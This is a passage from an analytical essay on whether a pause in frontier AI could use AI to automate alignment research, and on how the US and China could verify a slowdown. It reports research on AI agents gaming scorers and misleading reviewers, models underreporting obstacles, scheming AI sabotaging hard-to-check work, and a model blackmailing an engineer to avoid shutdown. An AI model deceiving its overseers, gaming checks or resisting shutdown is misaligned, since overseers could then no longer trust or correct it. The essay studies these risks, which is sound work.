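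He worries more about conceptual research, and would use experimental research to make conceptual work easier to judge. For example, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from an AI, then see whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reach the same results. If they can, their method might also help people judge research that nobody yet knows how to check. Philosophy has fewer agreed answers to test against, but researchers could plant subtle errors in good arguments and see whether people find them with an AI's help.

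How far human-level AI can take alignment research depends on how much conceptual work is needed. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of top experts mainly by doing a lot more of today's experimental research. He expects that getting from there to safe superintelligence will also take important conceptual work. On that view, much of the work that is hardest to check would be done during the pause.

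### Why scheming spoils conceptual work first

People judge research partly by its content and partly by its source, and they rely more on the source when the content is harder to check. For example, someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because its authors are respected and reviewers approved it.

A scheming AI can behave well to earn trust, so its good record is weak evidence of how it will do work that matters to its plans. People then have to check the work itself, and they are worst at that in conceptual research. If an AI is asked to make a training script run faster, people can time the script. But an AI asked whether a safety argument is sound can approve a flawed one, and experiments may not reveal the flaw until the next system is already in use.

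The AI can also deliberately do mediocre work. This is hard to notice in conceptual research, because nobody knows how good the work could have been. Ordinary scientific review offers little protection, because it developed to catch mistakes and occasional fraud and has rarely faced sustained sabotage by the researchers who produce most of the results.

Carlsmith thought the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming. If human-level AI researchers arrive soon and resemble those models, they might not scheme either. If they do scheme, he hopes people can detect and prevent it. As a last resort, people could get experimental work from scheming AIs and check it very thoroughly, but he finds this frightening and would do it only until people had an AI they could trust.

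Detecting scheming has become harder in one respect. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A model with this ability can plan without leaving a written record for people to check. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

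The alternative is to look inside the model. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, says the team long aimed to understand neural networks completely but now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These priorities are sensible if human-level AI is close, but they also suggest that a pause in the next year or two would begin without any tool that reliably shows what an AI is trying to do.

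### Honest mistakes that nobody catches

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people could end up confidently wrong even if no AI ever schemes. Geoffrey Irving, one of its four authors, later argued that a company should now stop even without an agreement.

On one account, automated research has to estimate how likely the next AI system is to be scheming. Testing this directly would be far too dangerous, because it would mean putting the system in a position to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much evidence these provide about the new system.

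Judging the combined evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is not scheming, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, they have a 10% chance of all failing together. Treating their errors as independent would then make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if researchers did each study carefully and reported its limits honestly.

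Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of a model miss the same errors, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

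Most sciences recover from mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and a better theory corrected them. But in alignment, the correction might come only after people have started using a misaligned system.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI to make judgments that people make badly. Developers could train it on similar questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, or break each judgment into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Neither approach is ready, because people can't tell whether the skill has carried over to questions they can't grade, and existing methods for breaking up a judgment don't include a way to combine correlated answers.

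This is a strong argument against trusting a large body of favourable results. However, the paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often serious errors would go undetected. It proposes an experiment that would help, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

### AI agents that do alignment research

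Two studies from Anthropic show what AI can already do when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem that imitates people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from them. The agents had to find a training method that gets the strong model to perform as well as it can despite the wrong labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

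Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test.

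The results carried over only partly. The best method, developed on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, also worked on mathematics and programming. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, and they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences.

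The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and use the score to check whether the new answer was right. On the programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. When the researchers blocked these tricks, the agents found others.

The result on the third requirement was encouraging. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The researchers expect this to change if developers reward AI only for results.

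*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed in August with a broader test. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip, and a team could keep trying new methods for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the smallest improvement on flattery and the largest on exploiting loopholes in a goal.

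These methods generalized better. For all ten behaviours, they beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the people never got to see a result and try again, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

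The proposal needs an AI that aligns its successor, and one experiment comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version of Opus 4.8 had closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released version. The most successful method used only about 2,400 examples. But the score came from the same kind of automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

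A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve its plan. The rate is low, but the monitor may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Whether a fix works outside the test

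An agent that works to raise a score has no incentive to choose a real fix over one that works only on the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of fix can differ greatly. They studied why Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. But training directly on such scenarios mostly removed the misbehaviour that had served as a warning sign, without making the model behave better in separate audits of other situations.

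Another kind of training did carry over. In its examples, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, so the AI's own interests are not at stake. This training worked as well as the largest set of direct examples while using one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone.

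Later evidence is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose method carried over from one problem to some others, mostly in experiments on older models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome is hard to predict, because two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

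People therefore have to choose the tests for automated research very carefully. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests at once, and when they used only one, the results did not carry over. Using several tests helps with known problems, but not with failures that nobody has thought of or that are too rare to show up in testing, because the agents then have no score to improve.

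### Weakness at open-ended research

AI does much worse on tasks that have no score for it to improve. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning a project and running a pilot experiment. The two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

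GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably spot this mistake, but it is especially worrying for alignment because it could make a dangerous model look harmless in a safety study.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a weakness in a system that may have to review research by its own copies.

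Newer models do not always report on their work more honestly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two alignment tests, the company's newest models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions greatly reduced these omissions in OpenAI's coding tool.

METR found the same split between work with checkable answers and work that takes judgment. So AI can already do a useful part of alignment research faster and more cheaply than people, but it doesn't yet match top human experts across the whole job. That gap may close quickly. It matters most at the start of a pause, when someone has to decide which problems to work on and which results to believe.

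### Why mathematics is different

Mathematics has a way of checking AI's work that alignment research lacks. When someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. This helps because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI models sometimes produce convincing but false proofs.

Nobody had to trust Claude or read those lines, because a program checked the proof. If people have stated the theorem correctly and the checking program works, even a scheming AI cannot get a false proof accepted, so in mathematics the AI only needs to be capable.

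People can't yet use a proof-checking program to verify that an AI is aligned. They would first have to define exactly what it means for an AI to pursue what they intend, which they can't yet do. They would then have to prove that a particular network of billions of numbers does so in every situation it will meet. Even a flawless proof about a simplified model could leave open whether the real system resembles that model, which people would have to judge.

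Machine-checked proofs can still help with some of the work. Researchers can give AI the parts of alignment theory that they can state precisely, and AI that is good at proofs may also help them find better ways to state the problems. But a proof checker is useful only once people have specified a problem exactly, and much of the difficulty in alignment comes before that point.

### How checking limits the speedup

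In the formula for safety work, human checking limits the research speedup. If people can check a result in a tenth of the time they would need to produce it, the same staff can get through at most ten times as much research, however fast the AI is. The table assumes a six-month pause with 60% of the company's capacity devoted to safety.

| Time to check a result, compared with doing the work by hand | Highest possible speedup | Safety work done |
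|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 20× | 6 years |
| One tenth | 10× | 3 years |
| One quarter | 4× | 1.2 years |
| One half | 2× | 0.6 years |

The work that is hardest to check largely limits how much AI can speed up alignment research. Suppose half of the research is experimental and takes a twentieth as long to check as to do, while the other half is conceptual and takes half as long to check as to do. The maximum speedup is then about 3.6 times. Checking the experimental half instantly would raise it only to 4, but halving the time needed to check the conceptual half would raise it to about 6.7. Once AI can run experiments well, better ways of judging conceptual work would therefore speed up research much more than faster experiments would.

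People can avoid the limit by checking less. Carlsmith suggests letting the AI keep working while people monitor it and step in only if they see a problem. This makes sense for experiments that others will repeat anyway. With conceptual work, people would be relying on the AI's honesty for whatever they skipped, and they would be tempted to skip a lot because there would be so much research to check. AI can help with the checking, but copies of the same model may all miss the same error.

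### How much time is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough time, even with fast and honest AI researchers. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, shows some of what would take up the time, although the researchers in its slowdown ending succeed within months.

A problem can stay hidden after people think they have fixed it, as happens with OpenBrain's quick fixes in the race ending. Researchers who find the cause may have to start again from an earlier model, and the safer replacement may be slower at research, as Safer-1 is.

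Hidden failures reduce the benefit of having time to start over. Suppose each attempt to build a trustworthy AI takes two months and has a 10% chance of working, and the researchers stop at the first one that passes their tests. If the tests are perfect, the chance of success is 19% after four months and 72% after two years. If a fifth of the failed attempts also pass, the chances fall to 17% and 35%. Bad tests do little harm in a short pause, because the researchers will probably fail anyway, but they remove most of the benefit of a longer one, because the team is likely to stop early with an AI that only looks trustworthy.

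The more hopeful view is that a lot of ordinary research would cut the risk greatly. Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail supports this view. They had Claude rewrite the sample answers to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, and that step alone lowered misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%. Safety teams have many such improvements to try and too few people to do it. If human-level AI can do this work in bulk, even a few months could make a large difference.

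Both views are consistent with current models mostly behaving well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most of today's models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The post uses a graph by Anthropic's Chris Olah that shows different beliefs about how hard AI safety will be, each as a probability distribution.

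Much of the dispute about time is over that spread, because it determines how quickly the chance of success rises with each year gained. The next table shows three made-up beliefs about how many years of ordinary human research it would take to solve alignment. In each, every doubling of the work within the range is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. In this example, AI makes safety research ten times faster, so a six-month pause yields five years of work.

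| Years of work that alignment needs | Chance of success after 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 50 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Between 1 and 1,000 | 23% | 43% | 67% |
| Between 10 and 1,000 | 0% | 15% | 50% |

Someone who holds the first belief expects half of the possible benefit to come in the first six months, and would be reluctant to risk much for the last eight years. Someone who holds the third expects a six-month pause to achieve nothing and most of the benefit to come after the second year. These two people could agree about how fast AI works, how likely it is to scheme and how dangerous superintelligence is, and still want pauses of very different lengths.

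The figures also depend on people being able to recognise success. If there is a 20% chance that they would accept a wrong answer whatever they did, no amount of time could raise the chance of success above 80%.

Nobody knows in advance which belief is right, but a pause would provide some evidence. Researchers could check whether methods that worked on one model still work on the next, slightly stronger one, and whether problems they thought they had fixed come back. If the methods keep working, a short pause may be enough. If they keep failing, alignment is probably the harder kind of problem, and a company with a six-month lead will have used up that lead by the time it learns this.

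## Whether rivals would agree and could check each other

A company whose lead runs out before it has solved alignment can keep pausing only if its rivals pause too. A pause of several years would need a deal between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. Both governments would have to want the deal, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

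### Why rivals race when both would rather slow down

Companies and countries face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains. AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks falling behind. The scores in this table are made up, and the American score comes first in each pair.

| | China slows | China races |
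|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by racing than by slowing down. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

Now suppose both governments believe that a superintelligence built in a race has a 50% chance of escaping everyone's control, which would leave both with nothing. Their expected scores are then halved in every case where either or both of them race.

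| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Neither side now gains by breaking a deal that the other is keeping, because racing alone scores 2 instead of 3. This is the stag hunt in Carlsmith's example. With these scores, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 25%. A country whose rival races anyway still does better by racing too, unless a second racer adds a lot of danger. For example, if the risk is 50% with one racer and more than 75% with two, the country does better by holding back.

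Fear of losing control also reduces how much checking a deal needs. At a 30% risk of losing control, a government should slow down only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. At a 50% risk, it needs to be only 33% sure.

But an agreement requires both governments to be afraid. If China puts the risk at 10%, racing alone is still worth 3.6 to it, so it races, and the United States has to race too, even if it is frightened. Good public evidence of the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections.

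A government can change the incentives for companies in its own country by punishing any that race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he has discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". The American government would be restraining companies that much of the country has invested in, since Axios links about 40% of the American stock market to hopes for AI. If one of the two countries races, only the other has the power to punish it.

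### Why China might accept a deal

The most common argument that China would agree to a slowdown is that it is behind. Alexander suggests in *Introducing Plan A* that a country losing the race should welcome an enforced tie.

How far China is behind the United States matters a lot. Ahmed (2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but calls Chinese developers "not far behind" in model intelligence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, as Kokotajlo expects, and the United States could safely slow down first. These are all Western assessments, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers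 it assesses.

China would suffer the same disasters. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, point out in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that mass unemployment, terrorists armed by AI and AI agents that escape control would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country built the system. Their article is the most optimistic recent case for a deal.

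In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. AI, however, might turn on the country that built it, and it would be extremely useful in a domestic power struggle. He was thinking of American democracy, but the Chinese Communist Party also has reason to fear a company or faction with its own superintelligence.

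### Why China might refuse

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that China would accept a slowdown that keeps it in second place for good. He therefore argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade, to give China a reason to accept a mutual deal.

This is a serious objection to freezing both countries at their present levels. It is weaker against the agreement in AI 2040, which sets a ceiling that Chinese companies can catch up to. But letting them catch up is one of the concessions Friedman expects Washington to reject. Terms that attract either country put off the other, unless both are frightened enough to prefer a tie to winning the race.

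A threat to cut off trade is also hard to make convincing while American policy is unsettled. In early December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US technology controls as caught between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, with a middle path most likely. China can also prepare for a cutoff. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, reports that plans to restrict advanced memory chips leaked nearly six months before the restrictions took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.

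China might also have to give up something it values. Plan A would forbid new releases of models with downloadable weights. The House Homeland Security Committee sees Chinese releases of such models as a state-backed strategy to make the world depend on them.

Finally, a call for restraint looks suspicious to rivals when it comes from the leader. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares on 1 June, called for a way to pause AI on 4 June, and released two new models on 9 June. The paper accepts that Anthropic has real technical worries, but also describes the call as useful marketing for a company that investors had just valued at $965 billion.

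### Where governments stood in late 2026

By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement.

Trump's statements in November leave it unclear whether the United States would agree. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", on condition that they did not put the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A verified agreement could meet his condition about China, but it would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to robust regulation,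 because Chinese inspectors in American data centres would be much stronger regulation than anything US companies face now.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said people must always keep control of AI and proposed a set of principles called the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. A slowdown would need disclosure and independent checks, and the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the listed subjects don't include a limit on how capable AI may become.

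Chinese scholars have discussed a slowdown more openly than the Chinese government has. The Fudan analysis, which is not an official position, is skeptical of a slowdown. It says that a company could announce a pause but keep improving its models in private, that no independent body exists to check, and that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside the deal. It adds that eight American technology companies agreed in May to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, where foreign inspectors could hardly check it.

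More encouragingly, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on 24 November about how the US and China might check each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It does not call for a slowdown, and the researchers say that practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

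Technical progress might not be enough. The talks in *AI 2027* fail for lack of trust, not for lack of a way to inspect.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI estimates that about three factories make the main processing part of nearly all advanced AI chips, though he calls the number speculative. He argues that inspectors could record everything that leaves these factories.

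Inspectors would also have to follow the chips all the way to the data centre, because a buyer may be a front for someone else. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei used shell companies to get round American export controls and buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. China had no reason to help enforce those controls, whereas under an agreement both governments would have to open their factories and sales records to inspectors. But a government that planned to cheat could still use shell companies to hide its purchases.

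Existing chips are harder to find, although large sites are fairly obvious because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, and Scher compares a site with 50,000 of them to a medium or large town. Inspectors could start from manufacturers' sales records, subtract the chips each country has declared, and search for the rest with satellite images and electricity data.

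Some records of chip sales don't show where the chips ended up. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes another gap that may have let Chinese companies buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. Nobody knows exactly how many they bought, according to FDD (2026), and American guidance lets companies keep using controlled equipment they bought without a licence.

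The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Scher is confident that inspectors could find large sites but unsure about small ones. He also warns that if a government knows inspectors will arrive in a year, it can spend the year building a secret data centre. Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so both countries would have that long to build one unless they let inspectors count chips before the equipment was ready.

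### What the hidden 1.5% could do

*AI 2040* assumes the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If inspectors miss 1.5% of it, a covert project could have the equivalent of 3 million H100s. At Scher's rate, these would use as much electricity as 3 million homes, though newer chips would need less. A project that size would be hard to hide in one place. In the scenario's worst case, China builds one under a hydroelectric dam.

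The AI Futures Project says a covert project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach a runaway in AI research. This can be roughly checked against Larsen's estimate for Plan A that a runaway takes about 6 times as long with a tenth of the computing power. If the same relationship holds at 1.5%, a runaway that would take one year with all the world's chips would take the covert project about 26 years, or 10 to 44 years across Larsen's range.

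But a runaway would probably start in one company, so the second row of the table compares the covert project with a company that has a fifth of the world's chips. The last column shows what happens if inspectors miss 5% instead.

| Who could complete a runaway in one year | Covert project with 1.5% | Covert project with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A project with all the world's AI chips | 26 years | 10 years |
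| A company with a fifth of them | 7.5 years | 3 years |

These results come from extrapolating Larsen's estimate well beyond the tenfold change it describes. They suggest that "more than a decade" is plausible but far from guaranteed, and depends heavily on how accurately inspectors count. If a runaway would take the company only six months, the figures in its row would be half as large.

The covert project could also use the research that Plan A makes public, including methods that the agreement forbids, so it might move faster than the table suggests.

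Kokotajlo still expects a project that uses smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones. This is somewhat reassuring while the ceiling on AI capability is rising, because the open projects would have far more AI for defence. But once the ceiling stops at the level of top human experts, a covert project that keeps going can overtake them.

A government with 1.5% of the world's AI chips could be dangerous even without superintelligence. If all the world's AI chips could run a billion AI workers at the level of top experts, that share could run 15 million. The government could put them to work on cyberattacks or weapons, although the other side would have many more for defence.

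### Whistleblowers and spies

Hidden chips still need people to run them. Scher estimates that the leading AI companies have 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that there are perhaps 100,000 relevant experts if hardware companies and others are included. Inspectors could interview these experts, keep track of where they work and protect anyone who reports a violation. Intelligence agencies could look for secret sites, and a country could demand an inspection of any building it found suspicious, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

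Insiders are much more likely to expose a large covert project than a small one. If each person on a project independently has a 0.5% chance per year of exposing it, a project with 500 people has an 8% chance of staying secret for a year, while one with 50 people has a 78% chance.

These figures support Dickens's warning that cheating gets easier to hide once AI can replace researchers, because a government could run a project with a few dozen trusted people and have AI do the rest of the work.

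### Seeing what a data centre computes

After finding each other's chips, rivals would still need to check what the chips are being used for. The simplest check is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In Scher's example, groups of 64 chips each process part of the training data and have to exchange large updates after every step. Slow connections make this training very inefficient, but they hardly affect a model that is answering customers, because the groups then exchange little data. The check would become weaker if developers learned to train models with less communication between groups.

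A more flexible method is to record what the chips do and test a sample of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system like this.

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between chips.
2. A very simple computer that the inspecting side trusts makes a digital fingerprint of each record, so the owner can't change it later.
3. The inspectors choose some records at random.
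4. A sealed facility with no outside connection runs that work again and compares the results.
5. The inspectors learn whether the work matches the owner's description, but do not get the model or the customers' data.

The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. Sampling can't reveal work on chips that the taps don't reach.

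The AI Futures Project estimates that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Kokotajlo estimates that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cost is therefore a much smaller obstacle than engineering.

Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that researchers don't yet know whether they can split the light in fast optical cables without weakening the signal too much, or whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps in time. The essay calls for trials, beginning with data centres that are allowed to run models but not train them. Larsen says work on converting data centres to this use has partly begun, but wants faster progress on audits that protect secrets and on reliable lie detectors.

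A government that owned the data centre would also try to defeat the equipment, perhaps by physically extracting secret keys from a device or using a laser to flip bits inside it. Monitoring features inside the chips face the same danger. Scher would prefer them in principle but does not consider them secure enough today.

### Whether human inspectors are enough

Choussat and Khoja think governments can start without any of this equipment. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, see how the company uses its chips, and question its staff, but could not change anything.

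AI companies already keep detailed records of experiments, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to Choussat and Khoja. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop them from starting training runs. They could also measure a model's capabilities before and after its final stages of training, and forbid changes that increased them too much. Choussat and Khoja believe these measures could work for many years while engineers develop better devices.

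The obvious objection is that each country would learn the other's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and governments can bribe insiders or hack the companies. Many research ideas probably do leak this way, but full access would reveal much more. Anthropic was unwilling to publish much of METR's evidence, and letting Chinese officials read its messages and code would be a much bigger step.

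The volume of inspection work is another problem. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use the company's own AI agents, or trusted AI from outside, to search for violations. But if the company's AI is scheming, it might leave out the records that matter, so inspectors would need AI from a different developer, and people would still have to check some of its conclusions.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* grants that Plan A is rigorous about things people can count, but points out that someone must still decide whether an odd figure is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. Suppose 1,000 data centres each produce one unexplained anomaly a year, and only one of those anomalies is caused by cheating. Inspectors who are used to innocent explanations might accept one for that anomaly too, and their government might prefer an innocent explanation if the alternative was ending the deal.

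Optimists about readiness have a good case, because human inspectors could begin work long before verification devices are ready. Even imperfect inspections would make it very difficult to hide a large training run inside a known company. Inspections are least useful for detecting new algorithms, which may begin as one person's idea. If researchers found a method that needed few chips, inspectors might see nothing unusual in the data centre or the electricity data.

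### Why a ceiling is harder to check than a halt

Under a complete halt, inspectors look for any large training run, whatever its purpose, and any large group of undeclared chips, because both are violations. MIRI's draft agreement comes close to a complete halt for new models by limiting training runs to far below the size of today's largest.

A ceiling at human level would still allow huge data centres to run AI for customers, train models up to the limit and do alignment research, so inspectors would have to know what the computing is for. A forbidden project might ask AI to think of better algorithms, which automated monitoring could not easily distinguish from a request to write ordinary software. Limits on the connections between chips hinder training, so they would not help against a project that only runs existing models. Scher calls checking whether anyone is using AI to work on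 AI development "a much harder problem".

Developing new algorithms requires experiments, which inspectors can look for. But alignment research requires experiments too, and a company could run hundreds of them and keep only the results that improve capability.

Small errors in separating permitted from forbidden research could give forbidden research an amount of computing power comparable to a covert project's. If a fifth of all AI chips are set aside for permitted research, and inspectors wrongly approve 5% of the work done on them, 1% of the world's AI chips are doing forbidden research with the inspectors' approval. That is two-thirds of the 1.5% that a covert project would use, and the wrongly approved research would have better equipment and wouldn't need secret power stations.

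Plan A starts with a halt on training, which would be fairly easy to check because data centres would be limited to running existing models. Inspectors would gain experience during the halt, before governments allowed training again. But a halt is harder to sustain than an agreement that allows training, because everyone has to give up more of AI's benefits. Governments therefore have to weigh how easily they can check an agreement against how willing they will be to stay in it.

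### What arms control shows

American and Soviet leaders faced a similar lack of trust over nuclear weapons. Under the START treaties, each country let the other's inspectors into its military bases to count warheads. Inspections continued for more than two decades, even through the collapse of the Soviet Union. Choussat and Khoja conclude from this that inspectors can also read work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

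The comparison works well for chips, which inspectors can also count, but less well for research. A closer parallel for research is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. Biological research has many peaceful uses, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing the convention.

Good inspections do not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down over the war in Ukraine, not because inspectors found hidden warheads. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a new US president disliked it or if the United States and China clashed over Taiwan.

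The Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has held up much better. But Scher notes that the market for those chemicals was about $10 billion when countries agreed to the ban, and guesses that the AI industry is around 30 times as large. Governments also had substitutes for the chemicals, while advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

Scher proposes punishing cheating in steps, starting with more inspections, then sanctions, and destroying data centres only as a last resort. The precedents are mixed. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions that most countries support. The Stuxnet computer attack damaged Iran's centrifuges but didn't end its nuclear programme. Attacking the data centres of a nuclear power would be far more dangerous.

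Anthropic cites the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, as an example of successful verification. Fudan University raises a different problem with this example. Missiles change slowly, but developers may release several generations of AI while diplomats negotiate one agreement. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on inspections first and letting a joint body revise the technical limits later.

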